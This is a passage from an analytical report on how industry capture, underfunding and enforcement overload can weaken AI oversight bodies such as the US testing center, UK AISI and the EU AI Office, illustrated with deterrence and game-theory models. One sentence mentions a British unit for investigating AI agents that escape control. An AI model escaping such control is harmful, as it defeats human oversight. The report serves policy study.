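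CAISSI's halt to publishing its assessments may therefore do more harm than its lack of legal power suggests. Suppose customers, insurers and investors can punish only the breaches they hear about, and losing a public source of test results halves their chance of hearing about one. In the deterrence formula, *L* falls from $200 million to $100 million. With no sanction, the developer cuts its safety spending from $69 million to $35 million, and the chance of a breach doubles from 25 to 50 percent. To restore the earlier spending with fines alone, an oversight body would need an expected penalty of $100 million, such as a $1 billion sanction with a 10 percent chance of detection.

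The true effect could be much smaller, since nobody seems to have measured how many buyers or insurers used the center's assessments. The effect would be close to zero for a danger that never influenced their decisions.

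## How does industry influence weaken an oversight body?

AI companies can weaken an oversight body by persuading legislators to give it less money or authority, or by shaping what its staff know and where they hope to work next. There is plenty of evidence that companies try to influence AI policy, but much less that they have captured any particular body.

Regulatory capture means steering a public body away from the public's interests and toward those of the industry it oversees. Capture can weaken the law, which lowers the sanction *F* in the deterrence formula. It can also discourage the body from looking for breaches or acting on them, which lowers the detection probability *p*.

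The formula also gives a rough estimate of what this influence is worth to a developer. In the earlier example with a $1 billion sanction, cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the developer's safety spending by about $51 million. The developer's total expected cost, including penalties and lost business, falls by about the same amount, so it would pay up to that much for lobbying that achieved the cut. With a $1 million sanction, the same lobbying would be worth only about $110,000, so giving a body more authority increases the amount developers would pay to weaken it.

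### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy, for example with campaign contributions and jobs. Industry has an advantage because each company has far more at stake than each voter does.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $100 million each and benefit 300 million people by $5 each. The total benefits are three times the costs. But each developer could justify hiring a large team of lobbyists to stop the rule, while a $5 benefit would hardly justify the time it takes a person to read it.

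Stigler thought that companies often prefer barriers against new competitors to subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every firm that entered the market. His evidence was limited. He found that American states with shorter railway freight routes had stricter limits on truck weights, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Trucks competed most with railways over short distances, so he inferred that the railways had influenced the limits. But thinly populated states would tend to have longer routes, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so sensible safety policy could produce the same pattern.

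The strongest version of the theory also conflicts with events in the 1970s and 1980s, when the United States removed many of the barriers that had protected airlines and trucking companies and passed environmental laws that industry opposed. Sam Peltzman's 1976 revision of the theory fits these events better, because the regulator in his model seeks support from consumers as well as companies and so rarely gives either side everything it wants.

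### What counts as proof

Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, a review of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, calls capture a "rather undisciplined political idea". The book, edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, tries to make the idea more precise. To prove capture by Carpenter's standard, an accuser has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry worked for that change and could plausibly have caused it. Showing that a rule happens to suit a company isn't enough.

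Carpenter also distinguishes Stigler's kind of capture, in which companies use strict rules to keep out rivals, from "corrosive" capture, in which they get rules weakened or left unenforced. An AI law with very heavy requirements might be a sign of the first, and an oversight body that never uses its powers might be a sign of the second.

Moss and Carpenter argue in the book's conclusion that capture is a matter of degree. When capture is weak, the industry makes regulation less useful but still better for the public than none, whereas strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation. According to the publication ProMarket, capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole regulatory system.

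### Why low capacity invites capture

A short-staffed oversight body depends on the companies it oversees for much of what it needs, including information. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models of this problem in which a legislature relies on a regulator to find out something a company would rather hide, such as a dangerous flaw. The company can then gain by persuading the regulator to keep quiet.

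An official will report the flaw if the reward for reporting it is worth more than what the company offers for silence. In frontier AI, the company could offer far more than that reward. A six-week delay might cost Anthropic almost $400 million on the earlier assumptions, while UK AISI pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year. Bribery is illegal, but an official may keep quiet without any offer, just because a good job at the company seems likely. There is no public evidence that this has happened at an AI oversight body.

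Access creates a similar problem for a body that tests by invitation. Suppose publishing a critical finding is worth *B* to the body, future access to the company's models is worth *V*, and the company will withdraw access with probability *q* if the body publishes. The body should publish only when

*B > q × V*

If *B* is 3 and *V* is 10, the oversight body will stay silent whenever it thinks the chance of losing access, *q*, is above 30 percent. Legal power to demand access brings *q* close to zero, so the EU AI Office has much less reason to stay silent than UK AISI or its US counterpart. UK AISI keeps much of its work private, but it would do so even without industry influence, to avoid publishing instructions for making anthrax, so its secrecy is poor evidence of capture.

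An oversight body's expertise matters even when a company discloses everything. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than the government does. Without enough skilled people to check such arguments, an oversight body has to accept the company's account or reject it blindly. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government partly for this reason.

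Recruiting from industry adds to the dependence. CAISSI has 30 to 40 people at most, so hiring four from one developer would make that company's former employees at least a tenth of CAISSI's staff. An executive at a technology advocacy group told Wei and colleagues that AI resembles nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts work outside the industry and would stay out of it after leaving government.

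### What experts say about AI companies' influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They didn't approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

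| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or promoting sympathetic ones | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Using technical or social prestige | 7 |
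| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Supporting politicians with money or favours | 4 |

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought companies weren't yet trying to shut out rivals because they hadn't made much money from AI. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

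One expert, voicing the group's most common concern, warned that companies' voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, would set the agenda for regulation. Two years later, SB 53 required large developers to write such policies, which fits the concern quite well. This could be capture, but legislators could also have started from existing practice because nothing else had been tested.

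The study can't show how often influence succeeds. The sample was small and not random, and experts may name a channel more readily after seeing it in a table. Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews also took place before any government was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so they provide little evidence of how companies treat an enforcer such as the AI Office.

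Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for similar channels in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them, most often attempts to shape public debate and cases of companies breaking the law or stretching its meaning. The companies and politicians involved often argued that regulation stifles innovation. But the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs, and its definition is broad enough to include ignoring copyright law, which a company may do without having any influence over the regulator.

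### Do companies flood regulators with evidence?

If companies' main advantage is information, that advantage might show up in the comments they send to government agencies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. It used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

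Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses were not especially likely to cite their own work. Of all citations to a commenter's own organisation's material, more than half came from 38 commenters, only ten of which were businesses.

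Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. That seems right for published evidence, but a developer's real advantage is what it knows about its own unpublished models. A comment that described an internal test without citing anything would add nothing to a count of citations. Companies can also share such information in private meetings, which leave no public comment to study.

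Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Companies may therefore leave formal argument to the associations that represent them. If so, a low citation count for businesses understates how much formal argument the industry as a whole supplies.

The study doesn't measure whether any of these comments changed a rule. It cites earlier research that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields. However, a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

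### Lobbying and campaign money

Industry has a clear advantage in lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry hired 85 percent of them. In the same year, 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. These figures measure access, which doesn't prove influence, because a government writing rules for AI has good reasons to meet the companies that make it.

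California's SB 53 shows how hard it is to prove that industry's access to lawmakers weakened a law. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits from the bill in September 2025, shortly before passing it. Technology companies had fought such requirements, so the change looks like corrosive capture. But the governor had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, and SB 53's supporters may have dropped the audits to avoid another veto. Even then, industry could have influenced the change indirectly, because OpenAI and others had opposed SB 1047. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to see the drafts, the meeting records and the governor's office's requests. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement, so such a requirement was politically possible in at least one state.

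In Europe, lobbying has had mixed results. Cédric O, a former French digital minister with a stake in the AI company Mistral, pushed for looser rules in the AI Act for companies like Mistral. The final act still covers general-purpose models, and Mistral has signed the act's Code of Practice. Birhane and colleagues say that successive drafts of the code grew weaker until its human rights protections became optional. The drafters kept duties on catastrophic risks, so industry may have had more success on some subjects than others.

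Campaign money affects oversight bodies mostly through the politicians who set their budgets and powers. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later pledged tens of millions of dollars, more than Congress gives CAISI in a year, to a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

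Such a fund could work without spending much, because a legislator who expects an expensive campaign against them may drop a bill before introducing it. The fund's effect is very hard to measure, because comparing legislators' votes on AI before and after it appeared would miss the bills they never introduced.

### When staff change sides

People move between government, think tanks and AI companies. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, joined Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Companies also pay for technical experts to work in congressional offices that could not otherwise afford them.

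Hiring former employees of AI developers may give government expertise that it can't get any other way. A former employee knows where a developer is likely to hide a weak result and which of its excuses are implausible. But the same person may share the company's assumptions, have friends there or want to go back. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. This could be because the experts explain why a bad proposal wouldn't work, or because they talk the office out of a good one.

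A Chicago Booth article on the revolving door notes that the debate has relied heavily on anecdotes. Bias and expertise should, however, affect former employees' behaviour differently. If they are biased, they should be easier on their old company than on its rivals, and easier on it than their colleagues are. If they mainly bring expertise, they should find more faults at every company, perhaps most of all at their old one. Officials hoping for a future job are harder to judge, because some may go easy on a possible employer while others try to impress it by being difficult to fool.

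Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann ran a test like this on American patent examiners in 2018 and found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, which supports the bias reading. But patent examiners make thousands of decisions that researchers can compare, while an AI testing body may examine a few dozen models a year. Such a body could get better evidence by having two teams test the same model separately, one with the developer's former employees and one without, and comparing their findings. The White House removed CAISI's director after four days over his past work at Anthropic, before he had made enough decisions for anyone to tell whether he was biased.

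### Do safety rules protect the leading developers?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and others argue that the leading laboratories want strict rules rather than weak ones so they can shut out smaller rivals. When Amodei proposed new legislation in November 2026, Sacks called the proposal regulatory capture, according to Axios.

Stigler's theory makes this a reasonable suspicion. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for companies of any size. If paperwork costs $5 million, that is 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter but 25 percent of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $20 million a year. A large company can also ask the government to require practices the company already follows, which costs the company nothing and forces competitors to catch up. OpenAI's request for California to require monitoring during training fits this description.

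Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies, from the printing press onward, provoke fear and then hasty laws, which tend to entrench established companies. He would instead rely mostly on general laws against fraud and harm, which courts can adapt to new cases.

There is only limited evidence that leading AI companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors. If that were their main aim, they should lobby for such rules in private as well as in public, but Wei and colleagues report that many companies are much less supportive in private. An economist they interviewed thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, since $5 million of paperwork would add only half a percent.

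SB 53 reserves its fines and most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it is poorly suited to protecting large companies from small ones. Amodei's proposed waiting period would first delay whichever company was ahead, giving its rivals time to catch up. A rule with high fixed costs and no exemption for small developers would be better evidence for Sacks's view.

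A rule may still be good even if developers support it for selfish reasons. In the racing model, a safety rule that binds every developer benefits all of them and the public. Carrigan and Coglianese similarly criticize Stigler for assuming, without showing, that private and public interests conflict.

Companies can also use accusations of regulatory capture to avoid regulation, which the essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* calls an "advanced move". Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture and cite a study that found such complaints helped justify deregulating Boston's ride-for-hire industry. A self-serving accusation can still be true, so the accuser's motives are no better a test of capture than the motives of the accused.

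Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that frontier developers need oversight but argues against a central AI regulator. He says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and he worries more about lobbying by other industries and professions. Doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies could all lose business to AI, and a single powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that protect their jobs. They might, for example, seek a requirement that a licensed professional check an AI system's work.

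This danger depends largely on what the regulator is allowed to do. A body that could only order changes to prevent catastrophic harm would have little to offer a lawyer worried about competition. A general AI regulator would have much more, and legislators might then leave it to settle political disputes that they should settle themselves. Ball acknowledges that interest groups will try to influence any form of AI regulation, so his argument favours a narrow body as well as his own preferred solution, competing private regulators. Those could be captured too. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, support the idea but warn that private regulators might help the companies that pay them to cheat. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

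Ball also doubts that Congress would fund a central regulator properly. His example is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had bipartisan support, but the bureau still lacks money and relies on outdated computer systems. If he is right, an AI regulator could come to depend on the industry for information and expertise even if no company lobbied to weaken it.

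## Can weak oversight become self-reinforcing?

In theory, weak oversight can make itself weaker, even without lobbying. If an oversight body can pursue only a few cases a year, each new violation makes the others less likely to be punished, which encourages more violations. Other models predict swings between strict and lax enforcement, or a body that stays mediocre for decades. AI oversight bodies are too new for their records to show which prediction is right.

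### When violations outnumber the enforcers

In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report for the US Justice Department, the public policy scholar Kleiman (2005) wrote that offenders, like prey animals, find safety in numbers. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) built a formal model of this idea in *The dynamics of deterrence*. They wrote mainly about crime but thought the results might also apply to regulation.

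Suppose ten AI developers must all follow a costly safety rule. Each saves $40 million a year by violating it, the fine is $100 million, and the oversight body can pursue three cases a year. If all ten violate the rule, each has a 30 percent chance of being fined. The expected loss is $30 million, which is less than the $40 million saved, so each developer keeps violating the rule. If only three violate it, each is certain to be fined $100 million, so each starts to comply.

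With *V* violators, where *V* is at least three, the expected fine is $300 million divided by *V*. It equals the $40 million saving when *V* is 7.5, which is the tipping point. If developers judge their risk by the previous year's number of violators, eight or more violators lead to universal violation and seven or fewer lead to full compliance. More generally, if a body can pursue *C* cases, the fine is *F* and a violation saves *G*, the tipping point is

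*V\* = C × F / G*

The table shows how it moves with the body's capacity.

| Cases the body can pursue per year | Tipping point | Expected fine if all ten violate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 violators | $10m |
| 2 | 5 violators | $20m |
| 3 | 7.5 violators | $30m |
| 4 | 10 violators | $40m |
| 5 | Above ten, so universal violation cannot last | $50m |

An oversight body that can handle only one case a year can sustain full compliance, because a developer that violates the rules alone is certain to be penalized. But if every developer is already violating them, increasing capacity alone won't end the violations unless the body can handle more than four cases a year.

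This difference makes cuts look harmless. Suppose everyone complies and the legislature cuts the body's capacity from three cases a year to one. Developers keep complying at first, but the tipping point has fallen from 7.5 violators to 2.5. If three developers then break the rule in the same year, perhaps because they are racing to release a model, each expects a fine of only $33 million, and the other developers start breaking it too. Returning to three cases a year would no longer restore compliance. The legislature would have to add four cases, twice as many as it cut.

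The trap depends on the oversight body being unable to expand its capacity as violations increase. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) found that several stable outcomes arise naturally when a government chooses its enforcement resources in advance and can't adjust them afterwards. AI oversight bodies are in a similar position because their budgets are set annually and skilled testers are hard to hire.

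The size of the fine also affects whether overload can undermine compliance. SB 53's fines are so small that a violation can be profitable even if California catches it every time, in which case the fines don't secure compliance even without overload. The EU can impose larger fines. If the fine is $1 billion and a violation saves $100 million, a body that pursues one case a year reaches its tipping point at ten violators, more than the nine companies graded in the AI Safety Index. But if developers expect the actual fine to be $200 million, the tipping point falls to two. Overload is therefore a danger for the EU AI Office mainly if developers doubt that it will use its full powers.

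The model also assumes that the body knows who broke the rule and lacks only the means to pursue them. In frontier AI, violations may be harder to find than to pursue. Limited means also make them harder to find, because staff who spend a year investigating one company cannot examine the others.

### Restoring order by naming a few firms

When everyone is violating a rule, an oversight body may not need more capacity to restore compliance. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) gives an example with two people. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty for violating is $15, and the authority can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each expects to pay $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both prefer to violate.

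Now suppose the authority announces that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al complies, since a certain $15 is worse than $10. That leaves Bob as the only possible violator, so he complies too. The authority punishes nobody, and its capacity doesn't change.

With ten developers, an oversight body that can pursue three cases could name three companies and promise to pursue them first. Once they comply, only seven violators remain, which is below the tipping point. Even if the body then chose its targets at random, each of the seven would expect a fine of about $43 million and would do better to comply, so the body needs to threaten only three companies directly.

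In theory, a body with capacity for one case could do the same by ranking all ten companies. The company at the top complies, which puts the second company at the top, and so on. This is much more fragile, because each company must trust that those above it will comply. If the top company decides to fight, it uses up the body's only case, leaving no capacity to act against the other nine. Kleiman's 2005 report instead suggests bringing one group under control, then moving the freed resources to the next.

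Companies also have to know about the threat. Kleiman and Kilmer found in simulations that concentrating enforcement reduces the punishment needed to tip a system into compliance, especially if warnings come first. Kleiman's practical examples are a probation programme and a crackdown on drug dealing, which are very different from regulating companies with large legal departments. A developer targeted this way would probably complain of unfair treatment, as OpenAI did when California sued it. A neutral criterion, such as starting with whoever released the most capable model, would make that complaint harder to sustain.

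### A regulator with no reason to enforce

In the overload model, the oversight body always uses the capacity it has. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It models three populations (users, developers and regulators) whose members copy peers who are doing better. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators whether to enforce them.

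The symbols are:

- *x*, *y* and *z*: the shares of users who adopt, developers who comply and regulators who enforce
- *cR*: what it costs a regulator to enforce the rules
- *v*: the further cost of punishing a violator
- *cP*: what it costs a developer to comply
- *u*: the penalty for a developer caught violating
- *bR*: the funding a regulator receives when a user adopts

In the baseline version, a regulator's gain from enforcing, compared with not enforcing, is

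*−cR − x(1 − y)v*

A regulator that enforces always pays *cR*. It also pays *v* when a user adopts a product from a developer that violated the rules, which happens with probability *x(1 − y)*. The regulator receives the funding *bR* whether or not it enforces, so the funding doesn't affect the comparison. Enforcing therefore always leaves a regulator worse off than not enforcing, and regulators gradually stop.

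Developers then follow. A developer's gain from complying is

*−cP + uxz*

which falls to *−cP* when no regulator enforces (*z* = 0). A larger penalty *u* makes no difference in the end, since nobody imposes it. What users do depends on how bad an unsafe product is. They keep using it if it is still better than nothing and abandon it if it does them more harm than good.

Alalawi and colleagues then tried two changes. In one, the government pays regulators a reward, *bfo*, for each violator they catch. The gain from enforcing becomes

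*−cR + x(1 − y)(bfo − v)*

which can be positive, but only while enough developers are violating. In the other, users can see each regulator's reputation and adopt only if it is good. A regulator that doesn't enforce then loses its funding, so *bR* enters the calculation:

*−cR + bR x + (bfo − v)x(1 − y)*

The table shows the regulator's gain, calculated with values from the paper's simulations (*cR* = 0.5, *v* = 0.5, *bR* = 4 and *bfo* = 2) and assuming all users are willing to adopt.

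| Version | Gain from enforcing if all developers violate | Gain if all comply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | −1.0 | −0.5 | Enforcement disappears |
| Reward for catching violators | 1.0 | −0.5 | Enforcement comes and goes |
| Reward, and users who check reputation | 5.0 | 3.5 | Enforcement lasts |
| The same, but enforcing costs 5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | Enforcement comes and goes, or disappears |

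The values in the second row produce a cycle. Regulators enforce only while more than a third of developers violate the rules, and developers comply only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Enforcement therefore brings compliance, compliance removes the incentive to enforce, and violations return once regulators stop enforcing. The cycle occurs only if unsafe products still have some value to users. If they do more harm than good, a reward alone may never persuade users to adopt AI.

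Users who check reputations can break the cycle because they pay the regulator for being reliable, even when it has nobody to punish. But they can't make up for very expensive enforcement. In the last row, the cost of 5 exceeds the funding of 4, so a regulator loses money once everyone complies. AI evaluations need scarce experts and computing power, which is why Alalawi and colleagues recommend public investment in testing capacity.

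The bleak baseline result follows almost directly from the assumption that regulators care about their own costs and funding and gain nothing from safer products. This describes UK AISI's researchers poorly, since many of them gave up far larger salaries. A public body's funding also rarely rises and falls with the number of people using AI. The model fits private auditors better, and Alalawi and colleagues were partly thinking of delegation to such firms. For example, the auditors that Illinois now requires could keep their clients even if they checked very little, unless somebody kept track of which auditors were good.

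A follow-up, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), cast doubt on the remedy by having the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the three roles. There was less trust and cooperation than the theory predicts, and making trust depend on reputation often made the simulated developers and regulators behave worse. But results varied between the two models, and a chatbot's choices in a described game are weak evidence of how real officials would act.

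### How one loss leads to another

An oversight body can also lose capacity when its budget shrinks, its staff leave, it receives less information, or the companies it oversees gain political strength. Each of these could form a loop in which a small loss of capacity causes further losses. Researchers do not seem to have measured any of these loops in an AI oversight body, so the case for them relies on theory and scattered examples.

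In the budget loop, a successful oversight body looks idle. In the example with ten developers, a body that can pursue three cases a year brings three when everyone violates the rule and none when everyone complies. A legislature that judged it by its caseload would think it most useful when it had failed completely. If legislators cut the budget of a body with no cases, they lower the tipping point without seeing any immediate effect. Failure can also threaten the budget, because opponents can cite it as proof that the money was wasted.

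A poorer body is also easier to influence. Center for Progressive Reform's *old and new capture* argues that larger budgets would help agencies resist pressure from special interests. The same reasoning implies that a budget cut weakens this resistance and makes it easier for companies to get the next one. UK AISI is in less danger of looking idle for now because it has found major gaps in every leading model, but that could change if models became much harder to break.

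An oversight body that loses staff can lose a larger share of its effectiveness than of its headcount. If departures make it a fifth less likely to examine the right conduct, a fifth less likely to recognise a breach and a fifth less likely to act on it, the detection probability almost halves. The most skilled testers have the best offers elsewhere and may leave first. Those who stay have more work and see fewer results from it, which is a particular problem for bodies whose employees accept low pay because they believe the work matters.

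Weak enforcement also reduces the information that authorities receive. In the earlier example under SB 53, a 20 percent chance of discovery made reporting an incident worthwhile only if reporting cost the developer less than $200,000. If the chance drops to 10 percent, the limit drops to $100,000, and developers report fewer incidents. The authorities then have fewer leads, which lowers the chance of discovery further.

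Finally, developers can use the savings from violations to fund lobbying against stronger oversight. When all ten developers in the example break the rule, each saves $40 million and expects to lose $30 million, so together they are $100 million a year better off than under full compliance. They could spend up to that much to stop the oversight body from getting the capacity to pursue five cases. This loop is probably weaker for frontier developers than for companies with thin profits, because a developer with Anthropic's revenue doesn't need the savings from a violation to hire lobbyists.

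Violations also weaken the industry's support for enforcement. A developer that follows a costly rule has a reason to back enforcement, because it wants its rivals to follow the rule too. An oversight body therefore has allies in the industry when most companies comply, but none when every company violates the rule.

### Do regulators decay with age?

The political scientist Marver Bernstein proposed in a 1955 book that regulatory commissions go through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. A reform movement demands action against an industry and gets a new agency, which begins energetically. The movement then loses interest. According to Weingast's (1978) summary in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, the industry is then the only group rewarding politicians for paying attention to the agency, and the agency comes to serve the industry.

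According to the theory, oversight can keep weakening without anyone acting in bad faith. Supporters turn to other issues once they have achieved their goal, while the companies still deal with the agency every week. The theory could easily apply to AI, because much of the political interest in oversight during 2026 followed dramatic incidents that people may forget.

Six years after his book, Bernstein himself wrote in the article *The Regulatory Process* that the idea of industries capturing their regulators had become accepted partly because it was repeated, and that in-depth studies were rare. The theory performed badly when researchers tested it. In *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, Meier and Plumlee (1978) followed eight agencies over their whole lifetimes. As the agencies aged, they did not necessarily lose political support, become more captured or grow more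 rigid.

Weingast instead proposed a cycle in which legislators respond to whichever groups vote or campaign on an issue. An agency drifts toward the industry when the public stops caring, but can shift back if the public starts caring again. He tested this on the budgets of agencies in five areas of regulation. He reasoned that serving an unorganised public costs an agency more than serving an organised industry, so a legislature that wants the agency to serve the public should give it more money. His model fitted the budgets better than the life cycle theory did in four of the five areas, and no theory fitted the Food and Drug Administration.

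Weingast called these results tentative, and some of the agencies were too young for a fair test of a theory about agencies in old age. His detailed budget figures for the workplace safety regulator OSHA, for example, cover only five years.

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) gives repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency as a reason capture might grow over time. Secret favours can't be enforced in court, so each side has to rely on the other wanting the relationship to continue. As a simplified example, suppose a company's goodwill is worth 1 to an official each year, and reporting the company would earn a single reward of 5 but end the goodwill. If the relationship has a 70 percent chance of surviving each year, the goodwill is worth about 3.3 in total, so the official reports the company. If the chance is 90 percent, the goodwill is worth 10, so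 the official keeps quiet.

According to Martimort, whether an agency ends up captured in the long run depends on how patient the politicians, the regulator and the company are, what each of them knows, and the institutional rules that limit the company's influence.

Short appointments, like the "tours of duty" planned for CAISSI, would leave less time for such relationships to form, but they would also send more officials into the job market. De Chiara and Schwarz show in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a company may prefer to influence officials through future jobs than through bribes, because everyone can see a hire. When a former official gets a good job, the next official sees that the company rewards those who help it. This can become an industry norm without explicit deals, so capture could persist even as officials change.

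Bernstein's 1961 article also suggests why AI bodies might do better or worse than older agencies. He thought the National Institutes of Health regulated vaccines more effectively than the Food and Drug Administration regulated its products, partly because it dealt with a few manufacturers instead of thousands of distributors. Rules that apply to a few frontier developers have the same advantage. But he also observed that when a technology is unsettled, as nuclear power was in its early years, officials have to consult companies constantly, which makes it hard to separate regulating an industry from promoting it. CAISI has a similar mix of tasks, since NIST's priorities for it include the adoption of American AI abroad.

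### What can stop a decline

The most familiar remedy for weak oversight is the policy response to a disaster. Bernstein listed crisis and catastrophe among the sources of demand for new policy. In the overload model, the size of the response matters more than its duration, so even a brief one could have a lasting effect. If a disaster gave the body in the example enough money to pursue five cases for one year, universal violation would end. One case a year could then keep developers in compliance, at least until several broke the rule together. An increase to four cases would only make violating cost as much as complying, however long the increase lasted.

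Relying on disasters to strengthen oversight is reasonable in an industry where they are frequent and survivable. For frontier AI, near misses would have to be enough. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, yet within about four months the EU AI Office had opened inquiries, California had sued OpenAI and Britain had announced money for a unit to investigate AI agents that escape control. Some of this may not have been a response to the break-in, and public alarm can fade before new staff arrive. Most of the action also came from outside the US federal government, which had recently weakened its own testing center.

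Courts can act when an oversight body is too weak or too friendly to developers to do so. California's Attorney General relied on older consumer and nuisance laws, and the nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November didn't need a regulator's permission. In many countries, people can also ask a court to order an agency to carry out its legal duties. That offers little protection to CAISSI, whose work isn't based on statute. Courts can also weaken oversight by overturning fines or ruling that a body lacks jurisdiction.

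A decline in one jurisdiction's oversight may matter less if oversight elsewhere stays strong. An American developer that sells in Europe would still face the EU's rules even if every American oversight body collapsed. States can also build on each other's laws, as Illinois did with California's. But competition between governments can also weaken oversight. Alalawi and colleagues note that developers may move to places with rules they prefer, and regulators may imitate whichever regime seems most successful. If governments measure success by how many AI companies they attract, they could copy the most lenient regime.

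### Spiral, cycle or steady state?

A feedback loop can reinforce a decline without causing a collapse. Suppose that every 1 percent of capacity a body loses leads to further losses of 0.3 percent through its budget, 0.3 percent through staff departures, 0.2 percent through missing information and 0.1 percent through lobbying. Each effect is small, but together they make every loss cause another 90 percent as large. An initial cut of 5 percent then grows to 50 percent before it levels off. If courts, public alarm and other forces restore 0.4 percent for every 1 percent lost, the same cut grows only to 10 percent. A true spiral requires each loss to cause another at least as large.

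These percentages are invented, but they show why studying one loop at a time would be misleading. In this example, the forces of recovery also act immediately. If the public reacts only after years of decline and then loses interest again, a cycle is more likely.

Sanctions that respond to violations can make a system more stable without making it safer. *Understanding the Interaction between Cyclists' Traffic Violations and Enforcement Strategies* simulated cyclists and traffic police. With a fixed penalty, violations and enforcement rose and fell indefinitely. When the penalty adjusted to the level of violations, both settled at steady levels. But at each of the three penalty levels tested, the steady violation rate was higher than the midpoint of the corresponding fixed-penalty cycle.

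The table brings together the conditions that the different models imply.

| Outcome | Conditions that favour it |
| --- | --- |
| Spiral | Capacity can't grow with violations, and violators have passed the tipping point; or each loss of money, staff and information causes another at least as large |
| Cycle | A body gains from enforcing only while violations are common; or the public responds late and soon loses interest |
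| Steady compliance | The body could deter everyone even if all violated at once; or it keeps its funding and reputation when it finds nothing wrong |
| Steady weakness | The fine is smaller than the gain from violating; or industry has some lasting influence that other groups keep in check |

An agency can disappoint the public for a long time without getting any worse. This steady weakness gets less attention than collapse but may be more common. Moss and Carpenter think a completely captured regulator is rare, if one exists at all, and report that recent research has cast doubt on some of the most famous cases of capture.

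The existing AI bodies seem to face different risks. SB 53's small fines suggest that its enforcement will stay weak however California's staffing changes. The EU AI Office's fines are large enough to sustain compliance, but the office could enter a cycle if its political support depends on recent scandals. UK AISI and CAISI impose no fines, so they can't be overloaded in Kleiman and Kilmer's sense. They are more exposed to losing staff, access and information. CAISI looks especially vulnerable because it is so small and has no statutory basis.

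## Have oversight bodies declined for good, or recovered?

The histories of five oversight bodies give little evidence that decline is unstoppable. The American regulators of offshore drilling and aircraft design both weakened over many years, then regained some strength after fatal accidents. The US government's AI testing center has weakened much faster, mostly because a new administration wanted something different from it. Its British counterpart's funding grew in the same period. The European Union gained powers over some AI companies while postponing its rules for others.

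### How the US center lost ground

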